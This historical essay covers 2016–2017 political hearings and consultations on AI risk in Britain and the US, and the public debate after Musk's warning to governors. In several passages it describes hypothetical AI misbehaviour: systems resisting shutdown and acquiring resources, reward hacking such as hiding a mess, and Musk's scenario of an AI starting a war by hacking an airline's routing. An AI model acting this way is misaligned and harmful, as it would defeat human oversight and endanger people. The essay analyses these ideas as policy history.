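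Cotton-Barratt found the estimates "surprisingly close" to one another. The agreement carries some weight, because the most-cited authors gave dates only slightly later than the AGI enthusiasts did, but people who cannot know the answer may simply tend to guess a few decades. He also described the milestone as human level "in almost all domains", a higher standard than the surveys' ability to do most jobs, and left out their assumption that progress would continue undisturbed. The surveys were good evidence that some specialists took the possibility seriously this century, but weak evidence for any particular decade.

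### What the organisations put in writing

The Global Priorities Project, a collaboration between FHI and the Oxford charity Centre for Effective Altruism, made a joint submission with FHI, CSER and FLI. The submission argued that Britain could make the best use of its expertise through a "Warnock-style" commission on AI. The philosopher Mary Warnock had led a government committee on the ethics of in vitro fertilisation in the early 1980s, and Parliament later created a regulator for the field.

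Cotton-Barratt sent a further submission in his own name, proposing a "community of interest" of AI researchers, social scientists, ethicists, industry and ministries. The Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI) requests also included a broad and global approach to AI, and regulatory bodies in both government and industry, according to the Oxford Martin School (2016), to which FHI belonged. In its own summary of Cotton-Barratt's evidence, FHI stressed a warning against policies based on an unstated assumption that there is a clear upper limit on what AI will be able to do. A reader could accept that warning without having a view on superintelligence, which probably made it easier to present to a committee concerned with jobs and driverless cars.

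The Warnock comparison had support outside these organisations. Jennings, who thought general AI very remote, had recommended the same model on the first panel because Warnock had engaged the public early, unlike the promoters of genetically modified crops. The model also suited people who wanted rules in place before the technology arrived. Peers were still using the comparison in January 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) records a speaker recalling that Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on embryo experiments when embryos could survive only two days outside the body. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty of regulating AI. An inspector can count the days in a British laboratory, but nobody in 2016 had an equally simple measure of when an AI system was becoming dangerous, and much of the research was happening abroad.

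Huw Price, the co-founder of CSER, was far more direct in a separate submission, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which dealt only with the long term. He told the members that I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, once tried to estimate the economic value of an ultra-intelligent machine. Good guessed that it might be worth a million times as much as the economist John Maynard Keynes, but warned that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the effect could be hugely good or hugely bad. Price also quoted Turing's prediction that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control".

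Price argued that commercial and security incentives would push developers towards such machines by default, because each step would be valuable in itself. He did not claim to know when they would arrive, and he thought a single decisive intervention by government was impractical because the field would keep changing. He asked instead for a permanent body under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser to monitor the long-term future of AI. He wrote that its remit should be explicitly long-term from the start, or short-term concerns would always push the larger ones aside. He coordinated his submission with one by Simon Beard of CSER, which dealt with the uncertainty in judging such risks.

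Cotton-Barratt's oral evidence did not fully match these requests. Matt Warman asked him whether Britain needed a council for AI ethics alongside the government's planned council for data science. He replied that data science ethics might be about the right foundation for now, and that people might need to revisit the question in a few years. A member who had not read the joint submission could reasonably have concluded that FHI saw no need for a commission yet.

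### The report of October 2016

The committee published its report on 12 October. Blackwood had left in July, and Mathias presented it as interim chair. WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016) quotes her as saying that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots in *Star Wars*. She and the committee mainly criticised the government for having no strategy for the skills people would need or for the ethical problems AI raised.

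The members discussed general AI in one paragraph of their introduction. They wrote that nobody had developed it, and that people still debated when it might arrive and whether it was possible at all. They left out the survey dates. They quoted the 2014 article in which Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek called it "potentially our worst mistake ever" to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. This warning, the strongest in the report, came from a press article rather than from anyone who gave evidence to the inquiry. The members also cited Price's submission there, but only to support the statement that general AI did not yet exist.

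On verification, the committee wrote that developers needed methods to check that AI was working as intended and did not behave in unwanted ways. It relied mainly on a joint submission from AAAI and the UK Computing Research Committee. AAAI had more than 3,000 members and described itself as the largest AI society in the world. The two bodies wanted developers to be able to test and prove the safety of systems before deploying them. Osborne added that researchers had concentrated on better performance and treated the interpretation of their algorithms as secondary. Cotton-Barratt had asked for much the same research, but also because systems might become far more powerful, a reason the committee did not mention.

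The report does describe a piece of FHI's research, without naming the institute. The members noted that DeepMind and academics at Oxford were developing a "kill switch", which would let people interrupt an AI system repeatedly without the system learning to avoid or manipulate the interruptions. The Oxford academic was Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, whose work addressed a simple version of the fourth part of the argument, that a system which scores points for finishing a task and loses them whenever somebody stops it may learn to prevent people from stopping it. The members also cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Both pieces of work became public in June, after Cotton-Barratt had testified. The members presented them as progress in software testing and did not suggest that anyone connected them to human extinction.

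The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee quoted Cotton-Barratt on AlphaGo, on making machine decisions transparent and on the privacy of medical data, all of which concerned systems that already existed or soon would. It did not use his remarks on alignment or his bright line for lethal decisions, and it relied on Moyes for its discussion of weapons. It also changed the sense of one of his answers. He had told the members that even if very powerful AI was decades away, its possible effects on society were important enough to deserve attention already. The committee cited that answer to support its argument that action was needed now because driverless cars and computers that help to diagnose cancer had already arrived.

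He told the members that the UK was "world-leading" in research on the long-term effects of AI, citing FHI, where he worked, and the Cambridge centres. The committee adopted this as its own finding and broadened it to say that Britain led the world in considering the implications of AI in general. Three or four small institutes with overlapping staff and donors were weak evidence for so broad a claim.

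The committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. Its members would include computer scientists, engineers, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, along with people from industry, campaign groups and the public. It would set principles for developing and using AI, and would advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". This could cover restraint on very capable systems, but the committee did not explain what it meant. The committee thought it was too soon for regulations covering the whole sector, which was consistent with Cotton-Barratt's advice and Buckingham's warning against red tape.

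The commission would be permanent and draw on many disciplines, which met most of the joint submission's request, but it lacked the explicit long-term remit Price had wanted. It would also deal with bias, privacy and liability, and nothing in its terms would stop those subjects from taking up all its time. The Future of Humanity Institute reported on its website that the committee, citing Cotton-Barratt among others, had acknowledged AI's potential to transform society. The committee had written of transformation, but it meant the effect of narrow systems on work and daily life.

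### The government's reply

The Alan Turing Institute wrote to the committee about the proposed commission within nine days of the report, and the government responded on 16 January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. Three days later the British Academy (2017) published a reaction from Genevra Richardson and Ottoline Leyser, who led its joint project with the Royal Society on data governance. They welcomed the government's "signal that it will draw on expertise" in finding the right principles and regulation for AI. Their wording suggests a promise to consult experts, which falls well short of setting up a commission.

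The members had little time to press for more because the inquiry closed on 3 May 2017, when Parliament dissolved for a general election. No standing commission on AI ever opened at the Turing Institute. In the November 2017 budget, ministers announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, with data first in its name, much as Cotton-Barratt had suggested to Warman.

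## The White House consultation and the first Senate hearing, 2016

While the House of Commons was collecting evidence in the summer of 2016, the White House ran its own consultation. In May its Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, announced a series of workshops and an interagency working group. One workshop, which OSTP held in June with Carnegie Mellon University, covered the safety and control of AI, and MIRI (2016) told its supporters that it had attended. On 27 June OSTP published a request for information. OSTP (2016) gave the public until 22 July to reply and limited replies to 2,000 words.

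The request listed "the safety and control issues for AI" third among its eleven topics. Anyone worried about losing control of AI could say so directly, whereas the Commons inquiry had left them to raise it as an ethical issue. Felten and Lyons (2016), two OSTP officials, reported that the office received 161 replies.

### The replies

Four of the six organisations concerned with advanced AI replied: MIRI, FLI, FHI and OpenAI. Huw Price wrote from Cambridge and repeated the story about I. J. Good and Keynes that he had told the Commons. OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) includes their replies alongside those of truck drivers, radiologists, software companies and members of the public. One citizen asked, "Haven't any of you seen Terminator?" and imagined a machine that understands people can turn it off and does not want them to. This is close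 to the fourth part of Bostrom's argument, except that the citizen thought the machine would have to become self-aware first.

The reply from Nate Soares, executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Stuart Russell at length. Russell wrote that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness" but a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions. Its designers have to specify a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, and the formula may not match what people value. Russell also argued, as Bostrom did, that a sufficiently capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources because both help it complete its task.

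Russell described the problem with the formula mathematically. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. For example, a routing program's choices might affect delivery time, fuel, noise and the danger to pedestrians. If its programmers score only time and fuel, *n* is 4 and *k* is 2, and the program will allow any amount of noise or danger for a slightly faster delivery. This happens without any malfunction, and a more capable program would find more of these trade-offs.

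MIRI compared this with writing a tax code, where lawmakers set incentives and people respond in ways nobody planned, though lawmakers can at least count on some goodwill and common sense from taxpayers. MIRI proposed research on stating goals correctly, making systems pursue them reliably, and limiting the damage when designers make mistakes. One way to limit damage was to design an objective that lets people shut a system down without giving the system a reason to prevent or cause the shutdown. MIRI thus gave officials the two parts of the argument, on goals and on self-preservation, that Bostrom had left out of his evidence to the Lords. It did not mention extinction or an intelligence explosion, and it advised against broad regulation.

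Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, was more explicit about the stakes. He wrote that AI might change from a tool that people use into an agent that carries out goals people give it. If systems became superintelligent, he wrote, they might quickly exceed human capability, and safety and alignment would become "questions of existential importance". He asked funders to put at least 5 per cent of their AI money into safety, including alignment and methods for understanding how systems reach decisions, citing biotechnology and nuclear power as fields where safety was already a major part of research. He also asked the United States to support international agreements on autonomous weapons. He thought it was too early to discuss legal rights for robots.

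FLI and MIRI both warned that developers who feared losing a race would cut corners on safety. Both recommended that developers cooperate, "perhaps through multinational and multicorporate collaborations", and the sentences around that phrase are nearly identical. Evidently one organisation borrowed from the other or both used a shared draft, so the two recommendations were not independent.

Bostrom replied for FHI with four research topics that he called "shovel ready", meaning that work on them could start at once. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces them. Scalable oversight means keeping a learning system on course when people can rarely give it feedback. Interruptibility was the aim of the "kill switch" research that the Commons committee would describe in October. Work on reward hacking tries to keep a system from taking its objective so literally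 that it finds a destructive shortcut. In value learning, a system infers what people want without being told, even though people are not perfectly rational. Nine months earlier Bostrom had asked diplomats in New York for a new field of research, and these four topics were specific enough for an American science agency to turn into a call for proposals.

Professional bodies accepted much of this research programme but not the reason for it. Stephen Smith, replying for AAAI, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom's book presented it, and that nobody should curtail research because of "false perceptions of threat". Yet he called research on safer methods urgent and wanted a new discipline of AI safety engineering. He also suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions where people could not keep up, a firmer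 restriction than anything MIRI requested. A group within the Association for Computing Machinery complained that the media gave space to "celebrity non-experts" and wrote that superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive.

The US Chamber of Commerce argued that fears of rogue AI rested on the idea of machines becoming sentient. This fairly answered the citizen who cited *Terminator*, but not MIRI, which had rejected the same idea. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". He then quoted FLI approvingly on the race between technology and wisdom.

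### The October report

OSTP published its report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, on 12 October, the same day as the Commons report. The OSTP report made 23 recommendations, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016). A committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, wrote the assessment of superintelligence, which MIRI quotes at length.

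The officials saw "a broad chasm" between existing systems and general AI, and agreed with what they called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. They then described the intelligence explosion, and wrote that if machines beyond human understanding controlled many critical systems, people could be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". This warning is blunter than the strongest one in the Commons report. But the officials attributed the scenario to science fiction and to "some influential industry leaders", and contrasted it with the hope of "many researchers" for helpful machines that operate safely.

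They concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", partly because those concerns were distant and partly because the right policies for the near and medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. They thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems while also investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

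This is a good argument for much of what the safety organisations had requested. People who expect only better cleaning robots and people who fear extinction both have reason to fund work on oversight and reward hacking. The argument is weaker on how fast AI should advance. A government has every reason to speed up AI development if the fears are unfounded, but if they are justified it may want a slower pace or an agreement with rivals, and FLI and MIRI had both warned about a race. Bostrom had told the Lords in 2014 that faster progress in computing might be unwelcome for this reason. The officials did not consider that case in their assessment.

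They also described people losing control of machines far more intelligent than themselves without explaining why such machines would act against human interests. Without that explanation, which MIRI and FLI had supplied in July, the danger does resemble science fiction.

Elsewhere in the report, the officials cited a survey in which 80 per cent of AI researchers expected human-level AI eventually and half gave it at least an even chance by 2040. That date was 24 years away, so it only just fits a consensus of "at least decades". The officials also asked researchers what would show that general AI was approaching. Some named success at broader, less structured tasks, such as having a robot do all the housework as well as a person. Others would look for one method replacing the separate methods used for different problems, or for progress on transfer learning, in which a system applies what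 it has learned in one task to another. The officials suggested tracking expert opinion through repeated surveys and prediction markets.

President Obama told *Wired* magazine something similar that autumn. He had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers, but thought it prudent to look for benchmarks of general intelligence, so that a later generation would be "able to see it coming and figure it out". His advice depends on the signs appearing early enough to act on. Bostrom doubted that they would, because he thought the transition might be quick.

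MIRI called the result "very promising" and the recommendations on general AI reasonable. MIRI had asked for research money and no broad regulation, and the report was consistent with both requests. Four weeks later Donald Trump won the presidential election, so the officials who had written the report would leave office in January.

### Cruz's hearing

On 30 November the Senate Subcommittee on Space, Science, and Competitiveness held a hearing titled "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired it, and Gary Peters of Michigan was the senior Democrat. *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, from Cruz's office, calls it the first hearing in Congress "focused solely" on the subject. The word "solely" is necessary because the Joint Economic Committee, to which Cruz also belonged, had held a hearing that May, recorded in *The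 Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation* (2016).

Cruz invited five witnesses, but Route Fifty (2016), a news site for state and local officials, counted four at the hearing. They were Greg Brockman, co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI; Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond and had spoken at the White House safety workshop; Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, which had co-hosted the workshop; and Steve Chien, who worked on AI for spacecraft at NASA. No witness came from FHI, FLI or MIRI.

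In his opening statement, Cruz compared AI with the assembly line and the internet, and quoted a forecast that AI could double economic growth rates by 2035. He said falling behind China or Russia would put the United States at a technological disadvantage and might affect national security. He mentioned "potential threats" in closing but did not say what they were.

### What Brockman wrote

*Statement of Greg Brockman* made three main requests: that the United States compete on AI applications but cooperate on basic research and publish it openly, that government measure progress in AI, and that industry and government coordinate early on safety, security and ethics.

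Brockman argued that openness was good business. Companies published their basic methods but kept the details of their products to themselves. DeepMind, for example, had published the techniques that taught a program to play Atari video games, but not its later work applying them to save energy in Google's data centres. Publication attracted the best scientists, many of whom had settled around American laboratories. Brockman wanted the government to maintain or increase its spending on basic research, which stood at about $1.1 billion for unclassified AI work in 2015. He did not ask for any particular share to go to safety. The 5 per cent FLI proposed would have been about $55 million a year, more than five times Musk's gift to FLI for safety research.

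Brockman based his case for measurement on two contests. In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held a race for self-driving cars over a 150-mile desert course, and the best car covered seven miles. Three years later six of eleven teams finished a harder course in a mock city. ImageNet, an image-recognition contest that began in 2010, was designed to be too hard for existing systems. In 2012 an academic team won it with a neural network, which set off the current boom in AI. Brockman wanted new contests for systems that act in the real world. He also asked the government to monitor the whole field, forecast its progress and predict when important applications would arrive.

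This was the most useful of his requests for anyone worried about superintelligence, because good measurements would show whether general AI was close, though he did not present it that way. He also wrote that "we're moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones". By "general" he meant systems that combine several abilities, solve many tasks and improvise when they run into trouble, so his claim conflicts less than it appears to with the "broad chasm" in the White House report.

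He argued that AI developers should consider safety as early as possible, unlike the internet's designers, who had added security as an afterthought and left companies open to hacking. He cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which he called a roadmap for research, as evidence that developers had begun to do so. He did not tell the senators what the problems were, and his statement mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction. He spoke about AGI directly in his 2018 testimony to the House.

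Brockman's closing argument is also hard to reconcile with the July replies. He wrote that the United States "must lead" in AI because the most powerful economy would eventually have to be the one that used AI most. FLI and MIRI feared the haste that such a contest could produce. Brockman limited the competition to applications, but he also wrote that a basic advance can lead to new companies and products within months.

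### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with four colleagues. X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, summarised the paper's five problems in its reply to the White House. A household robot can illustrate all five.

1. Negative side effects. The robot damages its surroundings while it pursues its goal. It knocks over a vase on the quickest route across the room, because nobody told it that vases matter.

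2. Reward hacking. The robot finds a way to score well without doing the job. In X's example, it covers up a mess instead of cleaning it.

3. Scalable oversight. The owner cannot check every action, so the robot has to behave well on the strength of occasional checks.

4. Safe exploration. A robot that learns by trial and error must not try something disastrous, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical socket.

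5. Distributional shift. A robot trained in offices goes to work in a factory, where methods that were harmless before may be dangerous.

None of these problems requires a machine more intelligent than a person, but the vase is a small example of Russell's unscored variable, and the hidden mess resembles the destructive shortcuts on Bostrom's list. MIRI expected the problems to apply to more advanced systems later, while X thought they were the right ones to consider when making "better and safer real-world products". People who disagreed about superintelligence could therefore cite the same paper, and that year Google, FLI, Horvitz and the Commons committee all did. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not include resistance to being switched off among its five problems, so Bostrom had to add it to his own list, as interruptibility.

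### Horvitz and Moore on the long term

Horvitz (2016), in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote more about safety than Brockman did. He described the gap between the laboratory and what he called the open world, where a system encounters situations its designers didn't anticipate. He discussed mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour, fail-safe design borrowed from other branches of engineering, and the risk when a machine hands control back to a person. He also warned that systems could be built to influence people's beliefs without their noticing.

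Horvitz addressed the long term in one sentence, which mentioned fears that smart systems might alter their own workings. Such self-modification is the first step of an intelligence explosion, but he did not say where it might lead or whether he shared the fear. He listed it with cyberattacks and unforeseen side effects as a subject for research. He also wrote that the values guiding autonomous systems should be aligned with those of people and society. His example was a car that has to weigh the safety of its passengers against that of pedestrians.

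Moore (2016) wrote mainly about what he called a war for talent. He estimated that one graduate with expert training in AI added between $5 million and $10 million to a company's profits, and warned that universities were losing the professors who trained such graduates. He mentioned general AI only as an opportunity that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, might open up. He thought AI systems might always have limitations and would therefore coexist with people.

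Moore called for "a science of safety, dependability, and trust" because the usual ways of verifying software do not fully work on systems that keep learning. Engineers had told the Commons the same in May. But his statement also listed "provable AI safety" among the great advances that North American professors had already made, which, read alone, could have suggested to senators that the problem was solved.

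### The demon question

The Computing Research Association (CRA), which promotes computing research in Washington, gave the fullest account of the discussion in *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”*. The CRA was an interested party, since Moore sat on its government affairs committee and Horvitz had served on the council of one of its bodies.

Cruz brought up Skynet and asked whether Elon Musk was right that developers might be "summoning the demon". The chair of the Commons committee had begun with the same Musk remark in May. Brockman, one of the witnesses, worked with Musk at OpenAI and told the senators in his statement that Musk and Sam Altman co-chaired it.

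The witnesses agreed that there was no imminent threat. Moore compared existing systems to "idiot savants" that "are only able to search the space we prescribe really well", as reported in The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016). He was right that such systems could not do much outside their speciality. But a system that searches a prescribed space very well is also the kind that engages in reward hacking, for example by discovering that it can hide a mess instead of cleaning it up. Narrow ability limits the harm this can do but does not prevent the behavior.

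Brockman said that general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away". The low end of that range was much sooner than the White House's estimate of "at least decades". He added that it was more important to work on questions people could already answer, which would help with later ones such as job losses. The Register also reports that he said the biggest risk was losing the openness that AI research then had. Horvitz thought there was a lot of hype about general AI.

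All the witnesses nevertheless told Cruz that people should start thinking about the dangers now. Horvitz said it was useful to imagine what could go wrong so that people could prevent it. Moore answered that Carnegie Mellon already taught its AI students about ethics and responsibility. The accounts of the hearing do not mention any senator asking, or any witness explaining, how a machine might escape control without becoming hostile.

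Other senators had different worries. Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016) reports that Peters pointed to the 35,000 people who died on American roads each year, 94 per cent of them because of human error. John Thune, who chaired the full Commerce Committee, asked how to win Moore's talent war. Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, also cited Musk, but for his prediction that robots would take so many jobs that people would depend on the government for a living. "If a whole occupation is suddenly displaced, what do we do?" he asked, and Inverse treated that as the main question of the day.

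Engadget judged that senators of both parties took the witnesses seriously. The witnesses' most frequent message was that Washington should spend more on basic research. According to CRA, the senators seemed particularly interested in removing barriers to innovation and AI adoption, and the danger of losing control took up only part of the discussion. CRA had its own reasons to stress research funding, but the written statements support its account.

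A Senate hearing does not require anyone to write a report or reply to one, so the witnesses' requests got no official answer like the one the Commons committee received. Cruz predicted that the hearing would not be the last, and another subcommittee of the Commerce Committee held a hearing on AI, *Digital Decision-Making* (2019), on 12 December 2017.

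## Elon Musk's warning to the US governors, July 2017

The chair of the Commons committee and Senator Cruz had each quoted a remark by Elon Musk to their witnesses. On 15 July 2017 Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX and co-chaired OpenAI, warned politicians about AI in person at the summer meeting of the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island. More than 30 governors attended the meeting, according to the association's *NGA 2017 Summer Meeting*. Musk spoke in the last session, in an on-stage interview with Brian Sandoval, the Republican governor of Nevada and the association's incoming chairman.

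Sandoval planned to spend his year as chairman on new technology, from drones to driverless cars, so that governors would stay "ahead of the curve", the Pahrump Valley Times reported. In the National Governors Association's *Nevada Governor Brian Sandoval Announces Elon Musk To Appear at NGA*, he said his state was proud to be home to the battery factory of Musk's company Tesla. The session was a conversation, not a hearing, so Musk submitted no written statement and nobody had to report on what he said.

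According to CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors*, Musk also met privately in Providence with the governors of Louisiana, Rhode Island and Connecticut, and discussed whether carmakers could sell directly to customers. Louisiana's governor had recently signed a law that Tesla said blocked it from selling cars there.

### The question about jobs

The Singju Post's unofficial transcript of the session contains errors. For example, it gives Nevada's tax incentives as $13 billion, though the yearly sums Musk mentions add up to little more than $1 billion. Its passages on AI closely match those in a second transcript, e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*.

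Before asking for more regulation, Musk spent the first half of the interview talking about Tesla, solar power and how states can encourage new companies. He complained that "regulations are immortal" unless somebody removes them, and recalled old laws that made a person with a lantern walk ahead of every car.

Sandoval then said somebody had asked him to raise the question of whether robots would take everybody's jobs. KPBS (2017) reported that he was grinning as he asked it. Before turning to jobs, Musk said that he had exposure to the most advanced AI and that people should be "really concerned about it". He said he kept sounding the alarm, but people would not know how to react until they saw robots going down the street killing people. Stuart Russell was trying to keep that image out of the debate on autonomous weapons that same year.

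Musk argued for regulating AI early. He said that governments usually set up an agency only many years after bad things happen and the public protests, and over the objections of companies. He thought this had been bad but tolerable for cars, aircraft, drugs and food, because accidents there hurt some people without endangering society as a whole. He called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and said that a government that waited to react would act too late.

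Musk also argued that a company that holds back while its rival builds AI expects the rival to crush it, and that its shareholders will ask why it is going slowly. He concluded that regulators have to make every company pause until the regulators are convinced it is safe to go on. FLI and MIRI had described the same race to the White House a year earlier, but they wanted developers to cooperate, whereas Musk wanted the government to slow them all down.

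He then returned to the question. He said that robots would do everything better than people and that transport, which he put at about 12 per cent of jobs, would be among the first kinds of work to go. He admitted that he was not sure what to do about this, and the second transcript records laughter. He called it "really the scariest problem to me", but it is unclear whether he meant unemployment or the end of civilisation, because he had moved between them without a break. Sandoval next asked about production of Tesla's new car.

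### The airliner example

Seven governors asked questions, the first five about solar panels on cars, computer security, cheap petrol, Tesla's share price and NASA. John Hickenlooper of Colorado, a Democrat, then read back his note of Musk's warning and asked whether he had it right. Musk said AI was, in his opinion, the biggest risk civilisation faced. Hickenlooper asked how leaders should deal with something so large.

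Musk advised the governors to learn as much as possible about AI and watch the pace of progress. He mentioned AlphaGo's victory and robots that could learn to walk within hours. But he thought the most dangerous thing was a "deep intelligence in the network", which was harder to picture than a robot because it had no body. He said it could start a war with fake news, forged emails and false press releases.

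Musk gave an example, which he stressed was purely hypothetical, based on the Malaysian airliner shot down near the Ukrainian-Russian border. In it, somebody tells an AI system to maximise the value of a share portfolio. The system could buy shares in defence companies, bet against companies that sell consumer goods, and then start a war. It could start the war by hacking into the airline's routing server, sending a plane over a war zone, and tipping off the forces below that an enemy aircraft was overhead.

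Like the machine in Bostrom's pi example, this system causes harm without malice. Its goal doesn't include peace or the passengers' lives, so it sacrifices both for a small gain. In a few sentences, Musk gave the governors an explanation that neither Bostrom nor Owen Cotton-Barratt had given Parliament in person.

The example still falls well short of supporting Musk's claim. It ends in a war, which could be terrible without ending civilisation, and the system does nothing to stop people from switching it off. A governor could also have taken it as a story of hacking and fraud, which are already crimes. Minutes earlier, Musk had told Governor Doug Burgum that every car needed a button that "no amount of software can override". Nobody asked him whether such a button would work on an intelligence spread across a network.

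### What he supported

Musk's strongest point was about the speed of progress. AlphaGo had beaten top Go players in public, years before many people expected a machine to do so. His argument for early regulation also follows from its premise that AI could end civilisation, because nobody could learn from such an accident. But he mostly asserted that premise. He gave no date for dangerous AI and no probability of disaster, cited no research, and offered only one worked example, the airliner.

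Musk appealed to private knowledge when he said he had seen the most advanced AI. He probably had seen unpublished work at OpenAI and at Tesla, which was developing driverless cars. He did not say what he had seen or why it alarmed him, and no governor asked. Others with similar access were calmer. Greg Brockman, who worked with him at OpenAI, had told the Senate the previous November that general AI could be anywhere from ten to a hundred years away.

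Musk's argument about competition was plausible, and he had firsthand knowledge of that competition through OpenAI. He predicted that most AI companies, though not his own, would "squawk" about regulation and threaten to move to China. He dismissed the threat by pointing out that Boeing and the carmakers had stayed in the United States. The comparison is weak because programmers can move far more easily than an aircraft factory, and a company that sells planes to Americans has to meet American standards wherever it builds them.

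### Ducey's objection and the proposed regulator

Doug Ducey of Arizona, a Republican, spoke last. He had spent much of his time in office removing regulations, and he was surprised that Musk wanted new ones "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". Borrowing an example, he said people would want to ban natural gas if they heard it described only as colourless, odourless and explosive, and then nobody would have it. He said he still did not understand what kind of regulation Musk wanted beyond "slow down".

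Musk replied that "the first order of business" was for the government to gain insight into AI, which it did not yet have. He proposed an ordinary regulatory agency that would first find out what AI developers were doing and make sure the government understood it, then write rules to protect the public.

This reply largely met Ducey's objection, since the government would learn about AI before writing rules for it. It also resembled Brockman's request that the government measure progress in AI. But Musk had already decided what the agency would find. Once officials were aware of the situation, he said, "people will be extremely afraid, as they should be". He had also told Sandoval that developers should wait until regulators were satisfied, which amounts to a licensing system. Regulators can't run such a system without a reliable test of safety, and Nick Jennings had told the Commons that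 nobody really knew how to prove the properties of adaptive systems in general.

Musk did not say which projects the agency would cover, whether companies would have to report to it, or what a governor could do. Every American regulator he named as a model was federal. Arizona could perhaps have inspected a laboratory in Phoenix, but it had no power to pause a rival in California, and under Musk's argument the regulator had to be able to slow every competitor at once. Governors were the right people to ask about car sales, because state law was the obstacle there.

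### Hickenlooper's account

Hickenlooper described the session in an interview with National Public Radio three days later (KPBS, *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). "You could have heard a pin drop," he said, and he compared being there to being in the presence of Alexander Graham Bell or Thomas Edison. The transcript includes laughter, which suggests that the room was not silent throughout, though Fortune (2017) described Musk as "unusually subdued". Hickenlooper said he had thought about this subject more than about anything else he heard that weekend.

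He agreed that governments should regulate AI before problems appear, partly because by the time they usually act, everyone has an interest to protect. But the dangers he described were powerful weapons and the ability to cut off a city's electricity or water. Criminals or a hostile state could use AI for either, so he had understood the session as a warning about attacks on infrastructure at least as much as about machines with the wrong goals.

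Musk suggested that several governors from both parties could work through possible solutions together, as some were then doing on health care. This was a way to start work on a policy, but he did not say what the policy might be. He later counted governors among the officials who had not listened to him.

### Zuckerberg and the researchers

About a week after the governors' meeting, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, answered viewers' questions in a live video. One viewer had recently watched an interview in which Musk called AI his largest fear, the World Economic Forum (2017) reported. Zuckerberg said he was optimistic and did not understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", which he called negative and "pretty irresponsible". He also thought people should not ask for a slowdown in AI, according to TechCentral.

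SlashGear's *Billionaire AI Battle* also quotes Zuckerberg as saying that people can generally use any technology for good or bad, so they need to be careful about what they build and how they use it. This is sound advice about misuse, but it does not address the airliner example, in which the portfolio's owner only wants a good return.

Musk replied on Twitter on 25 July that he had talked to Zuckerberg about AI and that "his understanding of the subject is limited". SiliconANGLE (2017) noted that Musk did not explain what Zuckerberg had failed to understand. Zuckerberg answered the same day with a comment that mentioned a prize-winning Facebook paper on computer vision, and Fortune (2017) took this as a reply to the insult. The prize showed that Facebook's researchers were good at getting computers to interpret images, but Musk had not disputed that, and neither man gave the public a reason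 to change its mind about the danger.

AI researchers offered better objections. Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI, told National Public Radio that people who expect machines to take over are projecting human motives onto them. He said the desire to dominate is linked to testosterone, not intelligence. His objection applies to Musk's example of robots in the street, but not to instrumental convergence, the fourth part of Bostrom's argument, which does not depend on a desire to dominate. Musk had not presented that part to the governors.

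François Chollet, a researcher at Google, wrote on Twitter that AI made a few existing threats worse but that it was "unclear that it creates any new ones". Musk's example fits this description fairly well, because hacking, disinformation and war already existed. Subbarao Kambhampati, who headed the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, agreed that society needed to discuss AI openly, but he thought Musk concentrated on "rather far-fetched" takeovers by superintelligence and was distorting the debate, according to Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk’s Warnings About Artificial Intelligence*. His predecessors at the association had told the White House much the same in 2016, though they also called research on safer methods urgent.

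Inverse's *A.I. Scientists to Elon Musk* went further, saying the scientific community thought Musk was wrong to be worried. But a few critics could not speak for the whole field. Many leading researchers had signed FLI's 2015 letter on beneficial AI, and Russell shared the concern about loss of control.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, questioned Musk's priorities. He said in Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems* that it was "always interesting" to hear Musk talk about AI killing people when somebody had died in a self-driving car that he built. The Providence session supports Calo's complaint. Musk told the governors that almost all new cars would be autonomous within ten years, and they could have regulated driverless cars on their own roads, but none of them asked him about the death.

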